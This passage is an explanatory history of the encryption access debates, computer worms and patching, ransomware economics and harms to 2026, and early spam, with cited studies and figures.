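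The FBI damaged its own case by overcounting locked phones. It repeatedly said it had been unable to open 7,775 phones in 2017. In 2018 it admitted counting some of them more than once, and the Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

Peter Swire, a law professor, argued that police were living in a "golden age of surveillance". Phones record where their owners go, companies keep lists of people's contacts, and cameras film the streets. Police in 1990 had nothing comparable. Swire's claim is true of policing overall, but these records don't help when the only evidence is in a chat that nobody outside it can read.

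Delay can harm an investigation even when police eventually unlock a phone. In December 2019 a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at a base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI took more than four months to open his damaged and locked iPhones, which revealed his contacts with al-Qaeda. The delay gave any accomplices time to hide evidence or flee.

Child abuse provides the strongest case for police access to encrypted messages. The victims are often too young or frightened to report it, so an image or message may be the first evidence anyone sees. David Wilson, an Englishman who posed as teenage girls online, admitted 96 offences against 52 boys and received a 25-year prison sentence in 2021. Facebook had noticed suspicious accounts and later supplied more than 250,000 of his messages. The National Crime Agency, which investigated him, said it might never have caught him if the messages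 had been end-to-end encrypted.

Meta, Facebook's owner, began encrypting personal messages on Messenger by default in December 2023. Reports of suspected child abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Much of that drop came from a new practice of combining related reports. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents, still about 7 million below the 2023 total, and the clearing house linked part of the fall to encryption. Many reports are duplicates or produce no useful leads, so these figures can't show how many victims investigators failed to find.

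### Salt Typhoon

Since 1994, the United States has required phone companies to make their networks easy to tap. In 2024, investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese state, had broken into several large American phone companies. The hackers recorded some calls and reached systems that the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders had used a Greek mobile network's wiretapping software to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

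In December 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advised senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, and kept that advice when it updated its guidance in November 2025. The FBI also advised Americans to use encryption, but it wanted companies to be able to unlock data for the courts. End-to-end encryption prevents companies from doing this, so the two agencies' advice was not fully compatible.

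### Britain's orders to Apple

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can serve a company with a *technical capability notice*, a secret order to maintain the means of carrying out warrants. The notice can require a company to remove its own encryption, but it doesn't authorise surveillance by itself. By January 2025 the Home Office had served one on Apple. The notice apparently targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which only the user holds the keys to most of their iCloud data.

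Apple stopped offering its optional end-to-end encryption setting to new users in Britain in February 2025, saying it would never build a backdoor. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* reports that British users can no longer choose this protection for their backups, photos and notes, although iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted. Police can now get data from people who would otherwise have turned on the setting, but a careful criminal can still encrypt files before uploading them. Law-abiding users lose a defence against anyone who breaks into Apple's systems.

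Britain's first order to Apple applied to iCloud users worldwide, according to a tribunal ruling based on assumed facts (Computer Weekly, *Home Office 'backdoor' seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users' data*). After the American government objected, Britain replaced it with an order limited to British users (Singh, *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*). Apple challenged the new order in July 2026.

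The Home Office refused to confirm that it had issued an order for access to Apple data, a refusal that lawyers for two campaign groups called farcical, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. In November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the Home Office had to confirm the order. The order remains in force, and the final hearing is expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *A victory for privacy*. The European Court of Human Rights, whose convention Britain has signed, ruled in 2024 that Russia had violated the right to privacy by demanding the means to decrypt Telegram messages. The court reasoned that weakening encryption for a few suspects would weaken it for everyone.

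### Scanning messages in Europe

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for child abuse images and grooming, even in end-to-end encrypted chats. Since the company can't read those chats, software on the user's phone would have to check each message before encrypting it, a method called *client-side scanning*. To find known images, the software would compute a short fingerprint of each picture and compare it with a list.

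The European Parliament rejected scanning of encrypted chats in 2023, and in October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed dropping compulsory scanning. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, a temporary law allowing companies to scan messages voluntarily expired in April 2026 after Parliament voted 307 to 306 against extending it. The member states revived it in July through what the German news site Netzpolitik, in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, called a procedural trick. The law now runs until April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

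By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). But on 1 December a leak revealed that Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. Netzpolitik reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association had warned that companies might then scan messages on people's phones. Parliament wants courts to order scanning only of suspects. The next talks were due on 8 December.

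More than 600 scientists wrote to the negotiators in support of Parliament's position, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. They argued that nobody can detect new abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. Even a 1% error rate would wrongly flag 10 million out of a billion innocent messages. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, replies that scanning only known suspects is not enough because abuse is too widespread. The scientists' objection is strongest for grooming, which software has to infer from a conversation. Matching known images is more accurate, though the scientists say offenders can evade it and it can still lead to false accusations.

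The Commission is also seeking wider police access to data. In its June 2025 roadmap, it promised to produce a plan in 2026 for technology to deal with encryption, and to provide Europol with new decryption tools from 2030. Such tools could help police open seized devices without requiring companies to weaken encryption for everyone else.

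## Computer worms and the repair of software, 1988 to 2009

Criminals can use the same kinds of software flaw that let police open a locked phone. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets somebody make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. An *exploit* is code that uses the flaw, and a *patch* is a software change that removes the flaw. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one vulnerable computer to another without anyone having to open a file. Nobody can recall a worm once it is spreading, so lasting protection has to come from changing the computers it could infect.

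### The Morris worm and the first response team

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at research centres. The worm spread by exploiting two flaws in common programs, guessing passwords, and using a feature that let users move between computers without a password. It destroyed no files, but it copied itself so many times that machines slowed to a halt. The press reported 6,000 infected computers. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, traces that figure to a guess based on MIT's machines alone. A Harvard researcher who questioned users elsewhere thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

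University programmers wrote repairs within about a day but had trouble distributing them. Nobody managed the internet as a whole, and people who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the repairs. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied patches.

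On 14 November 1988 the US government founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports and pass on repairs. William Scherlis, who had helped lead the response to the worm, later said it was good that many other teams followed, because nobody would have trusted a single team enough. In 1990 response teams formed an international forum, FIRST, which had more than 820 member teams by January 2026, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Such teams could have shortened the confusion in 1988, but later worms spread too fast for any team to contain.

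### Code Red and Slammer

On 26 June 2001 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in its web server software. Twenty-three days later a worm called Code Red used the flaw to infect more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown measured the outbreak by watching a large block of unused internet addresses. Ordinary users had no reason to contact these addresses, but infected computers contacted them while searching at random for other computers to infect.

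The researchers then tested 10,000 of the infected machines each day to see whether their owners had installed the patch. In the last week of July the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day, despite many warnings in the news that the worm would return on 1 August. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned. Many owners probably did not know they had anything to patch. Infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home, which suggested that many of the machines were office desktops running a web server without their users' knowledge.

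Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, warned in 2002 that much faster worms were possible. One appeared on Saturday 25 January 2003. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, but the new worm, Slammer, was small enough to fit in a single packet of data and needed no reply. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. The same group gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes. If each worm had started on one machine and kept up its initial pace, the outbreaks would have gone like this:

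| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 359,000 | 75,000 |
| Doublings needed to get there from one machine | 18.5 | 16.2 |
| Time per doubling | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Total time | 11.4 hours | 2.3 minutes |

An engineer who noticed Slammer when it reached 1,000 machines, about 85 seconds after it started, would have had little time to act. At that pace, the worm would have reached the remaining vulnerable machines in another 53 seconds, before which she would have had to identify it and persuade network operators around the world to block it. The worm's own traffic clogged the network and slowed the real outbreak somewhat, but Slammer still reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

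Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion, but Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it did not limit the number of infections. Blocking was also unusually easy, because Slammer used a channel that few essential services needed. The worm contained no instructions to do damage, yet its traffic disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but only computers that were already patched or shielded by a firewall were safe.

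### What Microsoft changed after January 2002

In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told employees in a memo to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features. The company stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months while thousands of programmers took security training and reviewed old code. In August 2004 it released Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP that turned several protections on by default.

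| Measure | What it blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Secure development rules, such as reviews of how an attacker might misuse a program | Flaws that programmers would otherwise have shipped | Flaws that reviewers overlook |
| Firewall | Uninvited connections from other computers, which worms need | Harmful attachments and web pages that users open themselves |
| Memory protections | Many attacks that send too much data to a program, so that the excess overwrites its memory and runs as code | Attacks that misuse code already in the program |
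| Automatic updates | Attacks on flaws that have a patch | Attacks on flaws that have no patch yet |

The Windows firewall shows why the default setting mattered. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but it was usually off, and most people never turned it on. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched less than a month earlier. The firewall, if turned on, would have stopped the worm from coming in over the internet. Microsoft later estimated that Blaster had infected at least 8 million computers.

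The Windows firewall did little good when owners had to turn it on themselves, because each of them had to hear the advice, understand it and act on it. Millions of Americans had likewise left their seat belts unbuckled. By changing the default, Microsoft could turn the firewall on for everyone who installed the update, and most users hardly noticed it afterwards. However, the change stopped some programs from working, and many companies delayed installing the update while they tested it.

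The Zotob worm, which appeared in August 2005, mostly hit computers running the older Windows 2000. Those running Windows XP with Service Pack 2 were largely safe, even without the latest patch. But attackers were also moving to email attachments and infected web pages, which a firewall lets through, so computer users' safety had improved less than the decline in fast worms suggests.

### Reporting and finding flaws

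Someone who finds a software flaw can publish it at once, which warns users but also helps attackers. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder first tells the developer privately and allows time for a patch before publishing. From 2000, CERT's policy was normally to publish 45 days after receiving a report, so that developers could not delay indefinitely. CERT eventually had secure channels to about 800 software developers.

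Even careful disclosure can help attackers. David Litchfield reported the flaw behind Slammer to Microsoft, which released a patch before the flaw became public. He then demonstrated an exploit at a conference, and later concluded that Slammer's author had used his code as a model. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from the patch itself, by comparing the old and new versions of the program. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues built software that did this automatically and produced working exploits for some Microsoft programs within minutes.

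*Bug bounties* are rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Netscape offered them in 1995, but most large software companies did not follow until after 2010. Matthew Finifter and colleagues (2013) studied three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Each programme cost a little under $600,000, about as much as employing one more security engineer, and found roughly a quarter of the flaws that the companies patched. However, governments and criminals may pay far more for an unreported flaw.

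Software can search for flaws too. Around 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed at least a quarter of them. Testers now use their method, called *fuzzing*, to try millions of unusual inputs on a program. Other tools use *symbolic execution*, which treats an input as an unknown and calculates which value would make the program follow each possible path. Microsoft used such a tool on Windows 7, and it found about a third of the flaws that fuzzing uncovered in how programs read files.

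Attackers can use the same tools, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that defenders gained more, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. A company can test its source code before release, while an outsider usually has to wait for the finished product. This advantage is greatest for companies that test and repair their own software and does little for a school that has nobody to install the patches.

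### Whether repair uses up the flaws

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, questioned in 2004 whether finding flaws did any good. Publishing a flaw might lead to 100 units of harm on computers without the patch. If attackers found it first, they might do 50 units of harm in secret before the flaw became public and led to the same 100. The expected harm from leaving the flaw alone would then be 150 units multiplied by the chance that attackers find it, so publishing would be better only if that chance were above two-thirds. Rescorla thought the chance was probably low for any single flaw, because software contains so many, and he found no clear evidence that discoveries were reducing the number left.

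Later estimates of that chance vary widely. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of exploits and estimated that other people found about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Trey Herr and colleagues (2017), using public records, estimated 15 to 20%. At those rates, other people would find between about a third and four-fifths of the flaws within seven years.

Faster patching also weakens Rescorla's argument. If automatic updates cut the harm after publication from 100 units to 20, publishing is better whenever attackers have more than a 29% chance of finding the flaw. Finding flaws and installing patches quickly are therefore worth much more together than either alone.

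Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) tested whether the flaws in a program become fewer as people find and fix them. They studied 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers give unusual priority to security. They found that 62% were already in the code when the study period began. According to their model, people reported one of these old flaws about every 20 days at the start of the period and about every 42 days at the end. They estimated that developers had by then found about two-thirds of the flaws in the original code.

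Repair can remove the flaws in old code, but it takes years. Later changes introduced the other 38% of the reported flaws, and a product that adds code faster than OpenBSD could gain flaws as quickly as it loses them. Reports might also have dropped because people were searching less for flaws, which Ozment and Schechter could not measure directly.

### Conficker

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent patch for a flaw that a worm could use. The Conficker worm appeared 29 days later and infected millions of computers, partly because about 30% of Windows machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Conficker made these computers into a *botnet*, a network of infected computers that one person can command. Every day they looked for instructions at 250 new web addresses, which the worm generated by formula. Cutting off the botnet meant blocking every address, because the worm's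 author needed to register only one to send instructions.

Microsoft, anti-virus companies, academics and the organisations that run internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to block the addresses that the worm contacted for instructions. The worm's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April 2009. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocks with more than 100 countries, and it blocked most of the addresses. *Conficker Summary and Review*, a report by ICANN, which coordinates the address system, calls trust critical to the effort.

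The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) reports that the working group's members considered keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet their biggest success. They were judging their own work, and the success was only partial. The author had moved nearly a million machines to the new version, which could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another. In April these machines installed a fake anti-virus program. According to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), close to a million people eventually bought it for $50 to $100. But most of the botnet stayed cut off from the author, and the attacks on internet infrastructure that experts had feared never came.

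The Conficker Working Group considered its inability to clean up infected computers its biggest failure. Conficker turned off Windows updates and blocked security websites, so infected machines could no longer get repairs automatically. Many other machines ran counterfeit copies of Windows, and their owners had no access to the patch. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by only 37% a year, and owners seemed to clean their machines more slowly than people replaced computers that ran Windows XP.

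Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that these centres had no visible effect on Conficker, while differences in technological development and in the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation between countries. The test was somewhat unfair to Germany's centre, which opened in 2010, after much of the country's response was over. Some providers may also have decided not to call customers because the botnet had been abandoned. But the machines were still vulnerable to other attackers, and The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 of them also carried GameOver Zeus, malware that criminals used to steal from bank accounts.

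## Ransomware and the limits of repair, 2013 to 2026

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. In 1989, before the web existed, somebody mailed out thousands of infected floppy disks and told victims to send $189 to a post office box in Panama, which was a poor way to collect money. Conficker's fake anti-virus program later relied on card payments, which a bank could refund or refuse.

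The CryptoLocker ransomware appeared in September 2013 and accepted payment in bitcoin. Campus Technology's *Attackers Change Tactics as Ransomware Payoffs Decline* (2025) explains that criminals like cryptocurrency because it hides their names, works in any country and makes payments hard to reverse. CryptoLocker spread through the GameOver Zeus botnet and, by the US Justice Department's estimate, took in $27 million in its first two months. Police shut it down in June 2014, but other criminals had already copied it.

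### A business with specialists

Most large gangs now split the work between a small core group, which writes the malware, runs the website and handles payments, and outsiders called affiliates, who break into victims' networks. Affiliates usually keep 70 to 80% of the ransom, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). The founder of a gang called The Gentlemen apparently ran a crew of affiliates for a rival, Qilin, until they quarrelled over an unpaid share. He then lured former colleagues away by offering them 90% of the ransom. Leaked chats suggest that about nine people run The Gentlemen, according to @IT's *2026年上半期ランサムウェア動向まとめ アサヒを襲ったQilinが首位* (2026).

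Affiliates don't have to break into networks themselves, because they can buy access from brokers who already have. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. More ambitious gangs buy exploits. In early 2021 the gang Cl0p used one, reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, to steal data from more than 100 organisations through a flaw in Accellion's file-transfer software. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly a quarter of them paid, bringing in tens of millions of dollars.

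Ransomware gangs mostly attack whichever organisations they can break into. Organisations are therefore at risk if they patch late or protect remote logins with only a password. Hospitals own scanners that run old versions of Windows and may need the manufacturer's approval for any update. Many councils and small firms have no security staff. Some of these victims also can't stay closed for long. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported on a clinic whose attackers demanded $1.5 million. The clinic negotiated them down to $435,000 over a weekend and was running again by the end of Monday.

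### WannaCry and NotPetya

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, probably because the NSA had warned it. On 12 May a worm called WannaCry used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and its makers demanded $300 in bitcoin from each owner. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

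WannaCry disrupted at least a third of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Their infected computers were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread that afternoon by registering a web address that the worm checked before attacking. The attackers collected only about $140,000.

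NotPetya, released on 27 June, was harder to defend against. Russian military hackers put it into an update for a Ukrainian tax program, so companies infected their own computers by installing updates, as security experts had told them to do. It used the same stolen NSA tool, but also took passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. One unpatched computer could therefore infect a network of patched ones. NotPetya looked like ransomware but gave victims no working way to recover their files. The White House put the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

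The shipping company Maersk lost nearly all the servers that controlled access to its network. It could rebuild them quickly only because a power cut had taken one in Ghana offline before the attack.

### A pipeline, a payments firm and a car maker

In May 2021 criminals entered the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American east coast. They used a stolen password for an old remote-access account that required no second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The malware hit office computers, and the company shut the pipeline as a precaution. During the five-day shutdown, thousands of petrol stations ran dry as drivers rushed to fill up. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, but the decryption program it received was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups.

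Attackers got into Change Healthcare in February 2024 through a login that lacked two-factor authentication. The company handles insurance claims for much of American medicine, so clinics and pharmacies that had never been hacked went weeks without being paid. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom. The gang's leaders disappeared with the share owed to the affiliate who had carried out the attack, and a second gang then demanded money for the same data. The attack exposed records on about 190 million people and cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion in 2024.

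Jaguar Land Rover stopped making cars for about five weeks after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that insurers helped to set up, estimated that the attack caused £1.9 billion in damage and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers. A supplier with excellent backups could still have lost its main customer for a month.

### Deaths in American hospitals

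In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay tested whether ransomware attacks on hospitals kill patients. They compiled a list of ransomware attacks on American health care between 2016 and 2021, 74 of which affected a total of 163 hospitals. They then linked the hospital attacks to insurance claims from Medicare, the public scheme that mainly covers people over 65.

Hospitals treated 17 to 25% fewer patients during the first week of an attack, and numbers recovered within about three weeks. Nearby hospitals took most of the patients who went elsewhere. Because the mix of patients might have changed, comparing everyone treated before and during an attack would be misleading. The researchers therefore focused on people already in hospital when the attack began, since the attack could not have affected who was admitted.

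These patients were sicker than average, since healthier ones had already gone home. To allow for this, the researchers measured how much more often such patients died than patients discharged in the previous five weeks, and checked whether the gap was larger at attacked hospitals than at others. They used two comparison groups:

| Comparison group | Extra deaths per 1,000 patients | Relative increase |
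|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the same state but a different local market | 7.7 | 20.7% |
| Hospitals attacked more than five weeks later | 12 | 36.0% |

The first result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The second comparison may be fairer, because hospitals that criminals eventually attacked probably resemble one another more than they resemble other hospitals. The published version, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), puts the increase at 34 to 38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

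In the working paper, deaths rose more in attacks that delayed care or turned ambulances away, as would be expected if the disruption was responsible. They also rose much more among Black patients, by over 60%. But the researchers found no similar increase in deaths measured up to 30 days after discharge. Some of the patients who died may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway. The study is still good evidence that these attacks kill people, though it can't show how much longer each victim would have lived.

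### Backups and insurance

A backup lets a victim restore its files without buying the key, provided that the attackers can't reach and delete it. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations that had been attacked and found that 66% of those whose data had been encrypted restored it from backups, up from 54% a year earlier. Organisations also need to practise recovery, because rebuilding a whole network in the right order is much harder than restoring one file. Hospitals need to rehearse working on paper as well.

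Gangs responded by stealing data before encrypting it and threatening to publish it, which a backup can't prevent. In the second quarter of 2026, attackers took data in 76% of the cases handled by Coveware, which helps victims recover and negotiate. But promises to delete stolen files are unreliable. When police seized the servers of a gang called LockBit, they found data that it had promised to delete, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen in 2026, and the gang then began extorting MIP's clients, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026).

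Insurance spreads the cost of recovery, and insurers can require better security before they sell a policy. After heavy losses around 2020, many raised prices and began to ask applicants for offline backups and a second login check. An insurer can't easily verify what applicants say about their security. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an Illinois electronics company, alleging that the company used the second check on its firewall but not on its servers, where it had also claimed to use it. Such partial protection is common. Sophos found that 97% of victims whose attackers had used stolen logins had the second check in place somewhere.

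Insurers also worry about attacks that hit thousands of customers at once. Merck, a drug company, claimed $1.4 billion for damage from NotPetya, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. American courts sided with Merck. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most destructive attacks by states, so companies may have no cover for another attack like NotPetya.

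### Seizures, sanctions and LockBit

Bitcoin gives criminals less anonymity than they first hoped, because every payment stays on a public ledger. A month after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the FBI recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins the company had paid. Governments have also imposed sanctions on gangs, services that launder their money, and companies that rent them servers. Sanctions can stop a victim from paying, since sending money to a listed group may be a crime, but a gang can change its name to evade them.

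In February 2024 police from Britain, the United States and other countries took over the website and servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang, with more than 2,000 victims and at least $120 million in ransoms. The police posted their findings on LockBit's site and in May named its alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. This damaged LockBit's reputation with affiliates, which was harder to rebuild than its servers. LockBit relaunched, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was no longer among the ten busiest gangs, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

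Ransom payments reported by banks and other financial firms fell by a third in 2024, to $734 million, according to the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) mentions police action against two gangs as a possible reason. But the number of incidents hardly changed, and LockBit's affiliates moved elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2026, 117 gangs listed at least one victim. The ten busiest had 49% of the victims, down from 71% in the first quarter, so closing any one of them would now achieve less. The police operation against LockBit probably reduced takings for a year or two, an effect similar to that of the 1995 methamphetamine shutdown.

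### Payment bans and product rules

If nobody paid, ransomware would be pointless for criminals. North Carolina and Florida have banned state agencies and local governments from paying. In July 2025 the British government said it intended to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy companies and hospitals. Other organisations would have to tell the government before paying, so that officials could warn them if the recipient was under sanctions.

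Refusals by these victims could matter most to criminals. In the Sophos survey, 72% of local and state governments whose data had been encrypted paid the ransom, a higher share than in any other sector. They probably pay because they are badly prepared, and banning payment doesn't give them better backups. Baltimore refused a demand of about $76,000 in 2019 and spent roughly $18 million recovering. Berlin's state government refused to pay in 2026, and the attackers published 5.8 terabytes of its data.

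A payment ban that covers some victims also deters gangs only if they choose victims by sector. Check Point, the security company that is the source of the figures for the third quarter of 2026, thinks they mostly choose by ease of access. Affiliates might still learn to abandon a British council after realising whose network they had entered, but the first few councils attacked would be harmed before then. An exemption for threats to life would protect patients, but criminals could also use it to identify victims who could still pay.

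Product security rules put the work on manufacturers instead. Since April 2024 Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software and connected devices to deal with known flaws and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. They extend the kind of default protection that Microsoft gave Windows users in 2004. But the Act will do little for older equipment, such as a scanner bought in 2015, and it won't stop an employee from giving a password to a caller who claims to be from the IT department.

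### Falling payments and continuing harm

Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, publishes the best-known yearly totals of ransomware payments. The totals in the table come from The Record, Campus Technology and IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*.

| Year | Payments traced |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million |
| 2022 | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion |
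| 2024 | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million |

The company expects its 2025 figure to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments, which would erase the apparent fall since 2024. It estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, a record low, according to The Record. According to @IT, Check Point reports that the share of victims who pay has fallen from 85% in 2019 to about 23%.

About 19% of Coveware's clients paid a ransom in the second quarter of 2026, a record low, according to ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026). A lower share doesn't always mean less money for criminals. The average payment almost tripled from the first quarter to the second, reaching $1.88 million, because a few law firms paid very large sums to keep client files private. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the share of clients paying rose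 slightly in the third quarter, when the average payment was $1.03 million and the median $400,000.

Estimates of the share of victims who pay depend heavily on whom the researchers count. Sophos found that 48% of victims with encrypted data had paid, about the same as in earlier years. Coveware's figure includes cases in which attackers only stole data, where victims pay less often, and its clients have all hired expert help. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) puts the share much lower, at just under 9% in the first eight months of 2026, but it counts only victims whose decision became public, and those who refuse have more reason to announce it.

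Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Coveware belongs to Veeam, which makes backup software, and Sophos sells protection against attacks. Their numbers may still be right, but Veeam benefits if executives believe that sensible companies restore their data and refuse to pay. The Treasury has no such interest, and its figures also show that payments fell in 2024, though they exclude unreported payments.

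Counts of attacks are even less reliable, since most come from the gangs' own websites. Check Point counted 2,830 listed victims in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, counted 2,627, of whom only 247 had confirmed an attack. Gangs mainly list victims who have not paid, so a fall in payments can by itself make attacks appear to rise. If the share of victims who pay falls from 60% to 25%, a gang that attacks 1,000 victims can list 750 instead of 400.

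Even if payments are falling, the harm may not be. The Jaguar Land Rover attack alone caused damage worth about three times all the payments Chainalysis traced in 2025. The hotel company MGM Resorts refused to pay in 2023 and estimated its losses at more than $100 million. Much of the harm comes from disruption, which begins before anyone decides whether to pay. In the Sophos survey, the average cost of recovery rose by 11%, to $1.7 million, while the median payment fell.

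Fewer payments could still reduce harm later by driving criminals out of business, though there was no clear sign of this by late 2026. Harm could also fall if gangs stole data without encrypting it, since a hospital can keep treating patients after a theft. Coveware sees a shift toward theft alone, but attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks in the 2026 Sophos survey, up from 50% the year before.

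### Unequal protection

Organisations that patched quickly, checked logins properly and kept tested backups became much harder to extort, but each had to do this work itself. In the Sophos survey, organisations with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped 46% of attacks before criminals could encrypt data or extort money, compared with 34% for those with 100 to 250. Coveware finds that smaller firms are more likely to be breached through unpatched flaws and weak remote access, while large ones more often face criminals who trick their staff. Better defences at large companies may have pushed some gangs towards smaller victims.

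The consequences of an attack are unequal too. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) found that in the first week of an attack, outpatient visits fell by 35% at rural hospitals and 22% at urban ones. The nearest hospital that had not been attacked was four to seven times as far away for rural patients as for urban ones. Many rural hospitals already struggle to pay for ordinary care.

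McGlave and colleagues recommend minimum security standards for hospitals and a requirement to plan for attacks. The US health department proposed such rules in January 2025, including a second login check and a plan to restore critical systems within 72 hours. It estimated that the rules would cost about $9 billion in the first year. Without funding to comply, a rural hospital that is losing money may have to choose between employing a security engineer and employing a nurse.

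## Spam, bots and automated abuse, 1994 to 2026

Spammers, who send unwanted messages in bulk, make almost nothing from each person they reach, but they can reach millions. In April 1994 two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their help with the American green card lottery in more than 5,000 online discussion groups. Readers were furious, but the lawyers claimed to have made $100,000 from an advertisement that cost almost nothing.

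### One buyer in 12 million

Advertising is profitable if the chance of a sale multiplied by the profit on it exceeds the cost of sending the message. Printed advertisements cost $250 to $1,000 per thousand to post, so they need a fairly high response. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how low the response to spam email could be. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages so that people who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy showed an error message at the checkout, so the researchers could count only attempts to buy.

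| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server | About 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

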